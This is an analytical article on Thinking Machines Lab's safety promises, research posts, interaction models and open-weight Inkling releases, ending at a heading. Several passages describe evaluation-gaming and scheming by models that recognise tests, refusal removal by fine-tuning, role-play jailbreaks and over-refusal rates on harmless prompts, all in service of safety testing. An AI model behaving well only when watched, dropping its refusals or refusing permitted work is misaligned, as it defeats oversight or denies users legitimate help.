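# Thinking Machines Lab's stated approach to safety and open science

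## The founding promises and the first published research, 2025

Thinking Machines Lab is an American company that builds artificial intelligence models and tools for adapting them. Mira Murati, who had left her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer the previous September, announced the company on 18 February 2025 and became its chief executive. Barret Zoph, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, became chief technology officer. John Schulman, who had co-founded OpenAI and then spent some months at its rival Anthropic, became chief scientist. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, an investor's profile of the company, also lists Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz as co-founders. Weng had been a vice-president at OpenAI focused on safety. According to Silicon Republic's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches AI start-up* (2025), the opening team had 28 people, and about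 20 people had come from OpenAI.

Thinking Machines Lab disclosed no funding at its launch. Turing Post, a machine learning newsletter, later reported that the company had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had a full commercial product. Its founding statement described it as "an artificial intelligence research and product company". The statement does not mention a legal form, so it does not tie the founders' promises to a charter or to the duties of a board.

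Understanding those promises requires a few terms. A language model is in effect an enormous formula, and its weights are the numbers in it that the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A developer may keep them on its own servers and sell access, or may publish them for anyone to download, in which case the model has open weights. Open weights alone do not make a model fully open source, since the developer can still keep the training data and code private. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behaviour, as when a hospital adapts a general model to its clinical notes. Alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour fit what people intend and value. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that they find its faults before others do. Fine-tuning can undo some of the alignment work,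 since a person with the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests as readily as a hospital can teach it medical abbreviations.

### What the founders promised

The founding statement complains that scientists' understanding of the most advanced AI systems lags behind what the systems can do, and that knowledge of how to train them is concentrated in a few top laboratories, which narrows public debate and limits people's ability to use AI well. The founders therefore promised, "We plan to frequently publish technical blog posts, papers, and code." They said this would benefit both the public and the lab's own research culture. The second reason is more interesting because it gives the company a selfish motive to keep publishing after the goodwill of the launch fades. Still, "plan" and "frequently" are weak commitments, and the list of things to publish omits models. Axios'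 *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* noted at the time that openness did not necessarily mean the models would be open source. The lab first published the weights of a model of its own seventeen months later, with Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026).

The founders wrote that "instead of focusing solely on" fully autonomous systems, they wanted to build multimodal systems (which handle sound and images as well as text) that work with people. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, two companies founded by other former OpenAI executives, which it described as more single-minded in pursuing AI more powerful than humans. The contrast seems fair as a description of emphasis, but the founders' sentence is a weak commitment because "solely" leaves room for any amount of work on autonomous systems. In the same statement, they also announced models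 "at the frontier of capabilities" in science and programming. The founders offered little argument for collaboration at this stage; the fuller case came in the mission essay of July 2026.

Thinking Machines Lab devoted one paragraph to safety, calling its approach "empirical and iterative". It held that the most effective safety measures come from combining proactive research with careful real-world testing, and it made three commitments.

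One founding promise was to keep "a high safety bar", which the founders described as preventing misuse of the models they release while maximising users' freedom. These aims conflict because a refusal that stops a poisoner will also stop some toxicologists, and the statement contains no rule for choosing between them. It also doesn't define "released". A company can watch for abuse and close accounts when a model runs on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the weights, so most of the prevention then has to happen before release.

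The founders also promised to share their best practices and "recipes" for building safe systems with the rest of the industry. In principle, outsiders can check this fairly easily by seeing whether the lab has published any, but they cannot say whether the lab is late because the promise had no timetable.

The remaining commitment was to speed up alignment research outside the company "by sharing code, datasets, and model specs". A model spec is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. Researchers who come across odd behaviour need the spec to tell a fault from a deliberate choice, and the training data to find out where the behaviour came from. This is the most concrete of the safety promises and probably the hardest to keep, because developers tend to guard good training data closely.

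The founders' approach rests on a belief that safety methods for current systems, such as red-teaming and monitoring after release, yield insights that, in their words, "will extend to future, more capable systems". That holds if stronger models have faults similar to those of weaker ones, but many alignment researchers worry about a model capable enough to recognise a test and behave well for its duration, in which case it would fail. The founders did not argue for this belief, name a level of danger at which they would withhold a model, or commit to outside testing.

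### Why identical prompts get different answers

The lab's promise to publish was the first to produce results. The lab opened a research blog, *Connectionism*, on 10 September 2025, and the blog's index lists four posts in under seven weeks. The first, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, has Horace He as its lead author and is a good example of what the lab meant by sharing science.

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Much of this variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A user can turn off this randomness by setting the temperature, a parameter of the draw, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time.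 In practice it does not, and the post tries to explain why.

Part of the answer is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals. But rounding alone doesn't explain the differences, because something must also be changing the order of addition.

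Many engineers blamed the hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) spread their work over many cores, and if each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition varies from run to run. Horace He replies that such operations exist but that a language model producing text typically uses none of them. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times returns identical bits each time. A server given exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers.

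To save time, a server handles requests that arrive together as one batch, so the batch size varies. Its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide up their sums differently depending on that size. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers alone. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a well-tuned kernel splits each row among several cores and combines the partial sums. This changes the order of addition, and the last digits round differently. Occasionally that difference decides between two almost equally likely tokens, and the texts differ from there because every token depends on the ones before it. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so to them the answer seems to change for no reason.

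To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

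The remedy is to make every kernel add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property that Horace He calls batch invariance. Three operations in the model involve long sums. Normalisation, which keeps numbers on a common scale, can assign each row to a single core, though this leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. Matrix multiplication needs one fixed configuration for all sizes, which made it about 20 per cent slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, was the hardest to fix. Ordinary kernels cut a long text into however many equal pieces will keep the cores busy. The lab's version fixes the size of the pieces, so the cuts fall in the same places however much other work the server has. It divides 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, where an ordinary kernel might make four of 250.

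With these kernels all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, and 55 seconds on the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent slower than standard vLLM. Horace He attributes much of the slowdown to software that had not yet been optimised. The lab released its kernels with a working example for vLLM, but not the changes needed for fixed-size attention pieces, which it promised to contribute soon.

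The post ends with an application to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the software that generates the attempts rounds numbers differently from the software that does the training, the model learns from attempts made by a slightly different version of itself. In the lab's run on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this. Making the two computations identical to the last bit prevented the collapse, but so did the usual statistical correction. The experiment therefore shows that the exact method is workable, but doesn't settle whether it is better than the correction.

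Outsiders took up the work quickly. Simon Willison (2025), an independent developer, found the case against the hardware explanation convincing. Twelve days after the post appeared, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, another open-source program for running models, had used the lab's released kernels to add deterministic operation while keeping several of its main speed optimisations, a direct benefit of publishing the code. The fix is only partial, however. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, traces unstable benchmark scores to the number and version of the GPUs as well as to batch size, and Horace He acknowledges that a different GPU may still return a different value. The fix is still of some use to safety testers, because a harmful answer is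 much easier to study when they can reproduce it exactly.

### Three posts on training

*Modular Manifolds*, which Jeremy Bernstein published on 26 September, is the most mathematical of the four posts. Training goes badly when the numbers inside a network grow too large or too small, and engineers routinely rescale the signals and the updates but seldom the weights. Bernstein proposes keeping each weight matrix W on a curved surface, the set of matrices for which WᵀW is the identity, so that no matrix stretches or shrinks its input along any of its main axes. Each training step moves the matrix in the best available direction along the surface, then corrects for the small distance it has drifted off. In a very small image-recognition test, with runs of under a minute, the method was more accurate than AdamW, a standard training algorithm, but took longer per step. It is unknown whether the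 method helps at the scale of a language model, and Bernstein presents it as an invitation to further research. The history of the idea illustrates the lab's argument for openness. Bernstein had solved a special case and publicly posted the general one as an open problem, and he then drew on a solution by Jianlin Su, a researcher outside the lab.

Three days later, Thinking Machines Lab published Schulman's post *LoRA Without Regret*. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction, W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W and γ is a constant. Practitioners had long used LoRA without knowing how much performance they lost. Schulman found that they lose none if the correction applies to all the layers of the network (many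 users had confined it to the attention layers) and has enough capacity for the information in the training data. LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning on datasets that exceeded its capacity, and in some settings it also did worse with large training batches. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at the smallest size Schulman used. A rough count suggests why. If each attempt at a problem yields about one bit of information, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while a correction of that size has about three million adjustable numbers. LoRA skips one of the three large multiplications in each training pass, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight software, has a guide of the same name with instructions for reproducing the results using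 its own training library.

On 27 October, Thinking Machines Lab published *On-Policy Distillation*, a project led by Kevin Lu on training a small "student" model with the help of a stronger "teacher". In reinforcement learning, the student learns only whether its final answer was right. Copying the teacher's answers gives it more to learn from, but only in situations the teacher would reach, so a student that makes an early mistake soon faces situations it hasn't trained on. In Lu's method, the student writes its own answer and the teacher grades every token by comparing the probabilities the two models give it. A student that scored 60 per cent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, reached 70 per cent in about 150 training steps. Lu estimates that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that further copying would have needed, although the lab extrapolated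 that baseline rather than running it. Lu credits the method to Alibaba's Qwen team, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the lab's work as independent confirmation of it.

Lu's second experiment is more relevant to safety than anything else in the four posts. The lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on those documents alone raised its score on questions about them from 18 to 43 per cent, but lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 85 to 45. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data reduced the loss, with scores of 36 per cent on the documents and 79 on instructions. When Lu then used the original model as the teacher, the scores rose to 41 and 83, so the model regained nearly all its old behaviour and kept the new knowledge. Customers who fine-tune a model can accidentally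 erase trained behaviour, and a way to restore it with little compute would be valuable if it also worked for a model's refusals of harmful requests. Lu measured instruction following, so whether the method would restore refusals is still a guess.

### Tinker and the grants

Lu ran these experiments on Tinker, the paid fine-tuning service the lab launched in October 2025. Customers write the training program and choose the data, while the lab runs the open-weight model on its own servers and carries out each training step on request. Schulman's result matters to this business because LoRA lets one server hold a single copy of a model along with many small corrections, each of which produces a different version of the model. The lab also maintains the Tinker Cookbook, a public collection of code that includes the recipe for Lu's method.

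The Cookbook is a real example of sharing, though part of its value depends on the Tinker service. In a note added to Lu's post in June 2026, the lab explained that it had retired the two Qwen models from Tinker and rewritten the recipes for newer models to keep the experiments reproducible. Anyone who wants to repeat the original runs must now find the old weights and the hardware elsewhere.

About a month after Tinker's launch, Thinking Machines Lab announced research and teaching grants that gave university classes $250 of credit per student, and research projects and open-source software grants starting at $5,000. The lab described the grants as part of its "commitment to open and collaborative science". Early recipients included a Stanford class on fitting language models to users' writing styles and habits, a Carnegie Mellon class on reinforcement learning and a computational chemistry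 group at Stanford. The grants widen access to work that otherwise requires a cluster of expensive processors, though they are also good marketing. None of these early awards went to research on misuse or on the control of advanced systems; grants for safety work came only in 2026. Companies have also reported results from using Tinker, including the forecasting firm Mantic in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines Lab.

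### What was missing from the blog

All four of the lab's 2025 posts are about methods of training or running models. None is about safety, and none came with a model spec or a dataset for alignment research. The lab had no model of its own that year for a spec to describe, but it could have published recipes for safe systems without one, since its researchers were already fine-tuning other developers' models and publishing the details.

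The lab did not keep up this pace either. The next post on Connectionism after 27 October appears to be Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026), dated 11 May 2026, more than six months later. Several founders left around this time. Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. None of them had led any of the four posts, so their departure does not by itself explain the gap, though losing a chief technology officer probably made it harder for a small company to publish "frequently". The May post introduces a model for live conversation by voice and video. In the post's two sentences on alignment and safety, the lab calls the field an exciting area of research and says it is collecting feedback and reviewing research grants.

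## The case for AI that works with people, May to July 2026

The founders had promised AI that works with people, but for fifteen months they gave little idea of what it would look like. The interaction model of May 2026 was their first example. Murati explained some of the thinking behind it in two interviews, and in July the lab made its full argument in an essay on its mission.

### Interaction models

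Most chatbots work in turns. The model waits while the user types or speaks, and it takes in nothing new while it answers. Developers of voice assistants usually add a separate program that detects speech and guesses when the user has finished. That program is far less capable than the model, and it reacts only to sound. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a user who asks such an assistant to count push-ups. The assistant may agree and then stay silent because it is waiting for someone to speak.

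The lab uses the term "interaction model" for a model built to take part in live exchange by voice, video and text. The model repeatedly takes in 200 milliseconds of sound and video and produces 200 milliseconds of output, often silence, so the exchange isn't divided into turns. Speech, pauses and interruptions all enter one running sequence, which lets the model learn in training when to wait and when to interrupt. It can translate while the speaker is still talking, point out a bug as a programmer types it, or tell a runner how long a mile took.

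A model on that schedule has no time for long reasoning, so the lab pairs it with a second model that can reason, search the web and use other software in the background. The interaction model sends the second model the whole conversation, keeps talking to the user, and brings in the results as they arrive.

The preview version, TML-Interaction-Small, has 276 billion parameters, or weights, and uses 12 billion of them at each step. The lab feeds lightly processed sound and small squares of each video frame straight into the main network, whereas many systems of this kind first use large separate networks to convert sound and images into a form the language model can use. It trained all the parts together from scratch. The system also uses batch-invariant kernels, which come from the lab's earlier work on reproducible answers. They now slow the whole system by less than 5 per cent, far less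 than in the 2025 prototype, although the two figures come from different systems. The lab also contributed some of its code for handling short chunks of data to SGLang.

The lab compared the model with voice models from OpenAI and Google:

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-realtime-2.0, most reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
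| Delay before replying, in seconds (FD-bench v1) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Coping with interruptions and background speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Intelligence and following spoken instructions, per cent (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |
| Answering spoken questions about a video, per cent (QIVD) | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 |

The model's timing is much better than its rivals'. Its intelligence is good for a model that answers at once, but OpenAI's model does better when it has time to reason. The lab also built or adapted tests of skills that turn-based models lack, such as counting aloud the repetitions in a video, and reported that no existing model could meaningfully perform the visual tasks. The lab's wider argument depends on people getting more or better work done with an interaction model than without one, but these tests all measure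 only how a model behaves in conversation.

The post quotes another developer's model card, which reports that some people who worked hands-on with a new model found it too slow and got less value from it, while leaving it to run alone for long periods drew out more of its coding ability. The lab sees this as a sign that developers have neglected the interface. A sceptic could reply that, for programming at least, leaving the model alone already works better.

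Sean Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, noted that smaller voice models such as Moshi could already listen and speak at the same time, as the lab's post acknowledges. He also suspected that the lab added the background model partly to get impressive scores. It raised the result on one audio reasoning test from about 76 to 96 per cent. He still thought that a model of this size with video was a real technical achievement, and that any fast conversational model will need a way to pass hard problems to a slower one. Semafor doubted that the product would set the company apart for long, since the leading labs are also improving their voice models and can release something similar.

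Besides two sentences on future research, the post briefly describes the model's safety training. The lab used synthetic speech to teach the model to refuse harmful requests in natural spoken language, and an automated red-teaming system to produce long conversations in which the model had to keep refusing. The model refused 99 per cent of harmful written requests in a standard test, about the same as its rivals. The benchmark table has no refusal rate for speech or video, where a live model's new risks lie.

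Eight days after the preview, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered outsiders several awards of $100,000, each with $25,000 in Tinker credit. It suggested four topics: independent tests of live interaction, ways to spot a dangerous request across voice and video in time to respond, visual explanations of complicated results, and methods for steering an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) while it is working.

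Thinking Machines' *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) lets recipients own their work and requires an open licence for anything they publish, but they need the lab's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions the company. Unless a separate agreement overrode this clause, a recipient who found a serious fault in an interaction model would need the lab's permission to publish the finding. Even if the lab never refuses, researchers who need its consent to criticise it are not fully independent.

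### Murati on superintelligence and checks on power

In WIRED's *Mira Murati Wants Her AI to ‘Keep Humans in the Loop’*, an interview from the week of the preview, Murati said she expected superintelligent machines at some point, and that keeping people involved was the best way to have many possible good futures. She does not oppose very powerful AI, but she wants people to customise their own advanced models and work with them. WIRED contrasted this approach with that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models can write whole applications from a prompt with little human help, and named Humans& as another start-up that puts collaboration first.

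Murati took the argument further in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang in early June, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She called autonomy "a very important part" of progress and admitted that it was quite a fast path, because it relies little on the messiness of people's daily experience. She thought developers had done much less to bring AI closer to human knowledge and intent. She compared the opportunity to the invention of modern numerals, a tool that changed what people could think about and let a child do sums that would be miserable in Roman numerals.

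Chang also asked about November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and made Murati interim chief. Murati said the board had no transition plan and that OpenAI would quite likely have imploded if she had not acted. She said that the character of AI leaders matters, but that people talk about it too much and discuss checks and balances too little, since well-meaning people also misjudge the consequences of their decisions. She concluded that governance should not depend on one person. Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, described this as a warning that the industry has "too few structural checks".

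Murati's remedy was to share knowledge and tools so that more people can take part in decisions about AI, and she gave this as part of the reason for the lab's more open approach. Published research helps outsiders judge a company's technology, but it doesn't give them a vote or prevent a chief executive from making a bad decision alone. To meet Murati's own standard, the lab would need to show who can overrule her, which its founding statement did not do.

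### Why intelligence might not be enough

On 10 July 2026 the lab published *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, its fullest case for collaboration. The argument begins with two twentieth-century thinkers. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that central planners fail because the facts they need are scattered among millions of people and change before anyone can gather them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called much human knowledge tacit, meaning that people know more than they can put into words. A chef adjusting a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display uses both kinds of knowledge. On this view, a very intelligent AI run from one place would face the same difficulty as central planners, who fail for lack of this knowledge rather than lack of intelligence.

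The lab cites Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to its automated production lines in 2014. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort, said that to master a machine, you need the knowledge and skill to teach it. The lab concludes from this that AI should be distributed. It says organisations should train models on their own knowledge and keep adapting them, while their staff keep doing the work that produces that knowledge.

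Hayek's argument does not apply as easily to AI. A planning ministry is far from the shops, but a developer can run a copy of the same model in every shop, where each copy reads the accounts and observes the customers. The model can then use local knowledge without any change to its weights. The lab replies that most current models are frozen after training and learn little from working with people. That is a fair account of current models, but developers might remove this limit by giving a central model a better memory.

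Machines can also acquire some tacit knowledge, because neural networks learn from examples and can pick up unwritten skills if someone records enough of those skills in use. An interaction model that watches and listens all day would record them very well. The lab wants AI that helps an organisation cultivate its knowledge, and rejects AI that captures a snapshot of that knowledge and is sold back as a standard product. The same technology could do both, and the difference is mostly who owns the resulting weights and whether the employees keep their jobs.

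The lab accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in some fields, and gives chess and mathematics as examples. It says that in both, the goal is fixed and easy to state, and nothing relevant is hidden, since the rules are universal and the whole board is visible. Everywhere else, according to the essay, intelligence alone is not enough.

The lab identifies two technical obstacles to AI that works with people. The first is the interface, "a small text box and a long wait", which is too narrow for people to convey what they know and too slow for them to correct a model as it works. The lab's interaction models are meant to address this. The second is measurement. The evaluation group METR publishes a widely cited chart of the length of software tasks that AI can complete alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The lab expects that progress to continue but objects that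 the chart leaves out what people and machines can achieve together. It offers no replacement because it believes that a lab cannot measure this by itself and that each organisation must judge whether AI makes its people better at their work.

This leaves the essay's main claim untested. Researchers could compare people working alone, a model working alone, and the two together on the same tasks. The lab has good reason to run this experiment, since it sells AI meant to work with people. If the pair did better than the model alone, and kept doing better as models improved, the lab would have strong evidence for its claim. If people eventually added nothing, as has happened in chess, the interface would matter much less.

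### Software and the pull of autonomy

Software complicates the chess and mathematics exception because so much of it has the same two features. A programmer who must make code run faster without changing its output has a fixed goal, with a result that a computer can check, and can read all the code. Fixing a known fault is often similar. These tasks have made software one of the easiest kinds of work to automate, and it is also the kind METR's chart tracks.

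The lab's argument fits other parts of the job better, such as deciding what the program should do, finding out why a customer dislikes it, or learning which strange piece of old code a supplier depends on. But once a team writes down its requirements and builds good automatic tests, an agent can do some work that once needed a knowledgeable colleague. The exception therefore covers a large and probably growing share of software work.

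Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small, the model it introduced in November, with reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) explains that the lab no longer relied only on automatic tests of the code. On many tasks, an AI grader also judged how the model had approached the problem. This supports the essay's view that good work involves more than a simple goal can express. But the extra judgement came from another AI, so the lab had found a way to supply some of this judgement without a person.

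The same announcement describes the model as more capable than its predecessors, "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work". In one test, models had ten hours to speed up programs for graphics processors, and Inkling 2 Small solved an average of about 54 of 69 tasks. The essay had said four months earlier that this sort of achievement gives an incomplete picture. The coding scores in the announcement also measure the model working alone.

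The lab had already addressed this in its essay, where it wrote that human participation "doesn't mean resisting automation for its own sake" and that a machine should do whatever it can do reliably on its own. It added that the machine should know when to act alone and when to ask, and should earn the right to act for someone over time, as a good colleague does. The founding statement also allowed for this, so the lab has not broken its word. But the coding results don't measure how well Inkling 2 Small judges when to ask for help, which would be useful evidence of the lab's distinct approach. They instead report behaviors such as checking its own work without being asked, which help most when the model is unsupervised.

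Commercial pressure may explain part of this. Cosmos Institute quotes and disputes the view that agents able to replace human labour completely are inevitable because they will be so much more useful than tools. It calls this "technocalvinism" because the view treats the future as fixed and leaves nobody to blame. That is a good objection to fatalism, but the pressure exists whether or not the outcome is certain. A lab whose customers compare models by their coding scores will find it hard to compete without models that work well autonomously, however much it prefers collaboration.

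### Decentralized alignment

The last part of the essay applies the argument about knowledge to values. A handful of companies now decide how the most widely used AIs behave. The lab argues that, however well each company does this, setting values at a single point makes it possible for someone else to take control of them. It adds that developers use their current model to generate training data for the next one and to judge its answers, so each model inherits the preferences of the last and every customer gets an AI with the same character.

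The lab links this to *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 work by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The work argues that governments and companies have reason to care about ordinary people partly because they depend on those people's labour and taxes, and that this reason would weaken if AI did most valuable work. Drago and Laine founded Workshop Labs, a start-up that has since joined Thinking Machines Lab, so their support for the project is not independent.

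The lab proposes decentralized alignment instead of one set of values. Many differently trained AIs would carry the values of their own users, and would disagree, compete and learn from one another. The lab insists that these values must be in the weights, arguing that written instructions change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. It adds that if instructions could change a model's core behaviour, an attacker could change it the same way, for instance through a malicious message that the model reads for its owner. The essay cites Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026), which proposes personal models that imitate a user's values to amplify the person rather than replace them, and that protect the user from other people's increasingly powerful AIs.

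A model with firm values of its own is indeed harder for an outside attacker to manipulate. But training values into the weights does not protect other people from the model's owner, who can train it to help with fraud or a weapon, and that change lasts. The essay concedes this, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie too close together to separate "the lions from the lambs".

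In a less extreme case, a landlord's model and a tenant's model could each serve its owner perfectly and still treat the other party badly. The lab compares its ecosystem of AIs to free speech and free markets, but both work within laws against fraud, threats and violence. The essay proposes no equivalent minimum for models, and does not explain who would enforce one after the owner has changed the weights.

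It is also unclear how much power the proposal would spread. Customers start with a base model that a developer has already trained, and many will change it only a little, so it may keep much of its original character. The essay also switches between individuals and organisations. A company that trains a model on its employees' skills gains independence from the big AI labs, but its employees may lose some bargaining power. A model owned by the employer doesn't resolve Drago and Laine's worry about people whose work is no longer needed.

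Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI and Harvard, reached a similar position without mentioning the lab. In *All Watched Over* (2026), published on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak argued that nobody, including a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and warned that people have often lost freedoms to real threats as well as imagined ones. Unlike the lab, Barak openly acknowledges that better AI has so far required ever more computing power, data and energy, which favours a few rich owners. Barak also differs from the lab in wanting developers to train guardrails into models, alongside democratic checks on whoever runs them.

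Commenters in a small discussion on the technology forum Hacker News were divided about the essay. One found some interesting observations in it but still considered it a start-up's publicity, and another thought it was a watered-down version of Branwen's ideas. The lab said it trained strong models, and a third commenter asked where they were. Five days after the essay, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling with its full weights, "so that people can make it their own". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described the release as a bet that businesses would prefer AI they can customise to AI rented from a few leading labs.

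The lab sees the same commercial logic as a safeguard. It argues that a company selling one model to everyone gains by absorbing what makes each customer distinct, while one selling customisation gains when its customers stay different. This gives the lab a reason to protect its customers' knowledge, but not to protect third parties from its customers. The essay states only an aim on that subject, which is to pursue research "that enables safer models without taking away ownership".

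## Safety testing and the release of model weights, July to November 2026

Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Both models take text, images and sound as input and produce text. They are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, modify and sell them. The lab said at the launch that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and much of its safety case depends on that claim.

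Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) briefly summarizes the tests. The lab's 31 July post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, describes them more fully and sets out a policy for later releases. Both July models were already public when the policy appeared.

### How the lab tested the models

The lab ran three sets of tests itself. The first covered offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards, and measured what the models knew and whether they could use it in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, including harmful requests to a model working as an agent with software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and across text, images and sound, so a model could not do well by refusing everything that seemed dangerous. In each set, Thinking Machines found the results "in line with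 other open-weight models".

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, tried to make the model break the lab's model spec. Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and hacking abilities. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, looked for sabotage, scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

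According to the lab, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. In some areas, the testers assessed the model's safeguards instead and found them not meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. That is a modest standard, since some of those models have poor safeguards.

It is less clear which version of Inkling-Small the outside testers examined, because neither the policy post nor the model card specifies it. The lab previewed the model on 15 July, and its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the preview version then went through two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Training that improves coding can also improve hacking ability, so tests of the preview would not fully cover the released model.

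### Refusing harmful requests

The cards include results from FORTRESS, a public test of how models respond to dangerous requests. Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests, describes it as 500 prompts that experts wrote to get harmful help from a model. They cover CBRN weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime and fraud. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer automatically. A companion set of harmless requests shows whether a model refuses too much. StrongREJECT is another test of harmful requests. In the lab's figures, higher is better throughout:

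| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, harmful prompts (%) | FORTRESS, harmless prompts (%) | StrongREJECT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inkling | Open | 78.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 86.3 | 90.1 | 99.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3 | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
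| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0 | 55.1 | 98.7 |

On the harmful prompts, Inkling beat every other open model on its own card, where the rest scored between 36.0 and 77.6 per cent. That lead depended on which models the lab listed. Two weeks later, Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) added MiniMax M2.7, an open Chinese model with a clearly higher score. Claude Fable 5 scored far higher still, but it handled only 55.1 per cent of the harmless requests well. GPT 5.6 Sol beat Inkling on both sets, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not fully explain Inkling's lower score on the harmful prompts. The StrongREJECT scores are too close together to separate the models.

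The lab admits in both cards that the models occasionally comply when someone phrases a harmful request indirectly or as role-play. It considers this normal for an open model and advises developers to add a separate filter, such as Llama Guard, that checks the model's inputs and outputs. This is good advice for a company running a public chatbot, but it doesn't address malicious users with private copies, who will not install the filter.

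### Versions trained not to refuse

Users who have a model's weights can also remove its refusals. Thinking Machines accepts that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" once the weights are public, so its researchers fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the CBRN and hacking tests on them. An ordinary model may do badly on such a test because it lacks the knowledge or because it declines to use it, and testing a compliant version helps show which. In the lab's experiments, the compliant versions gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open models.

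This was the most relevant of the July tests, but the lab's description of it as a study of "worst-case capabilities" seems too strong. The researchers trained the models to comply but do not report teaching them anything further about weapons or hacking, which a determined attacker with specialist material could try. The lab evidently regards the question as open. In August, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invited work on how far safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data and effort, and called the limits of that relationship "poorly understood".

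### What outsiders could check

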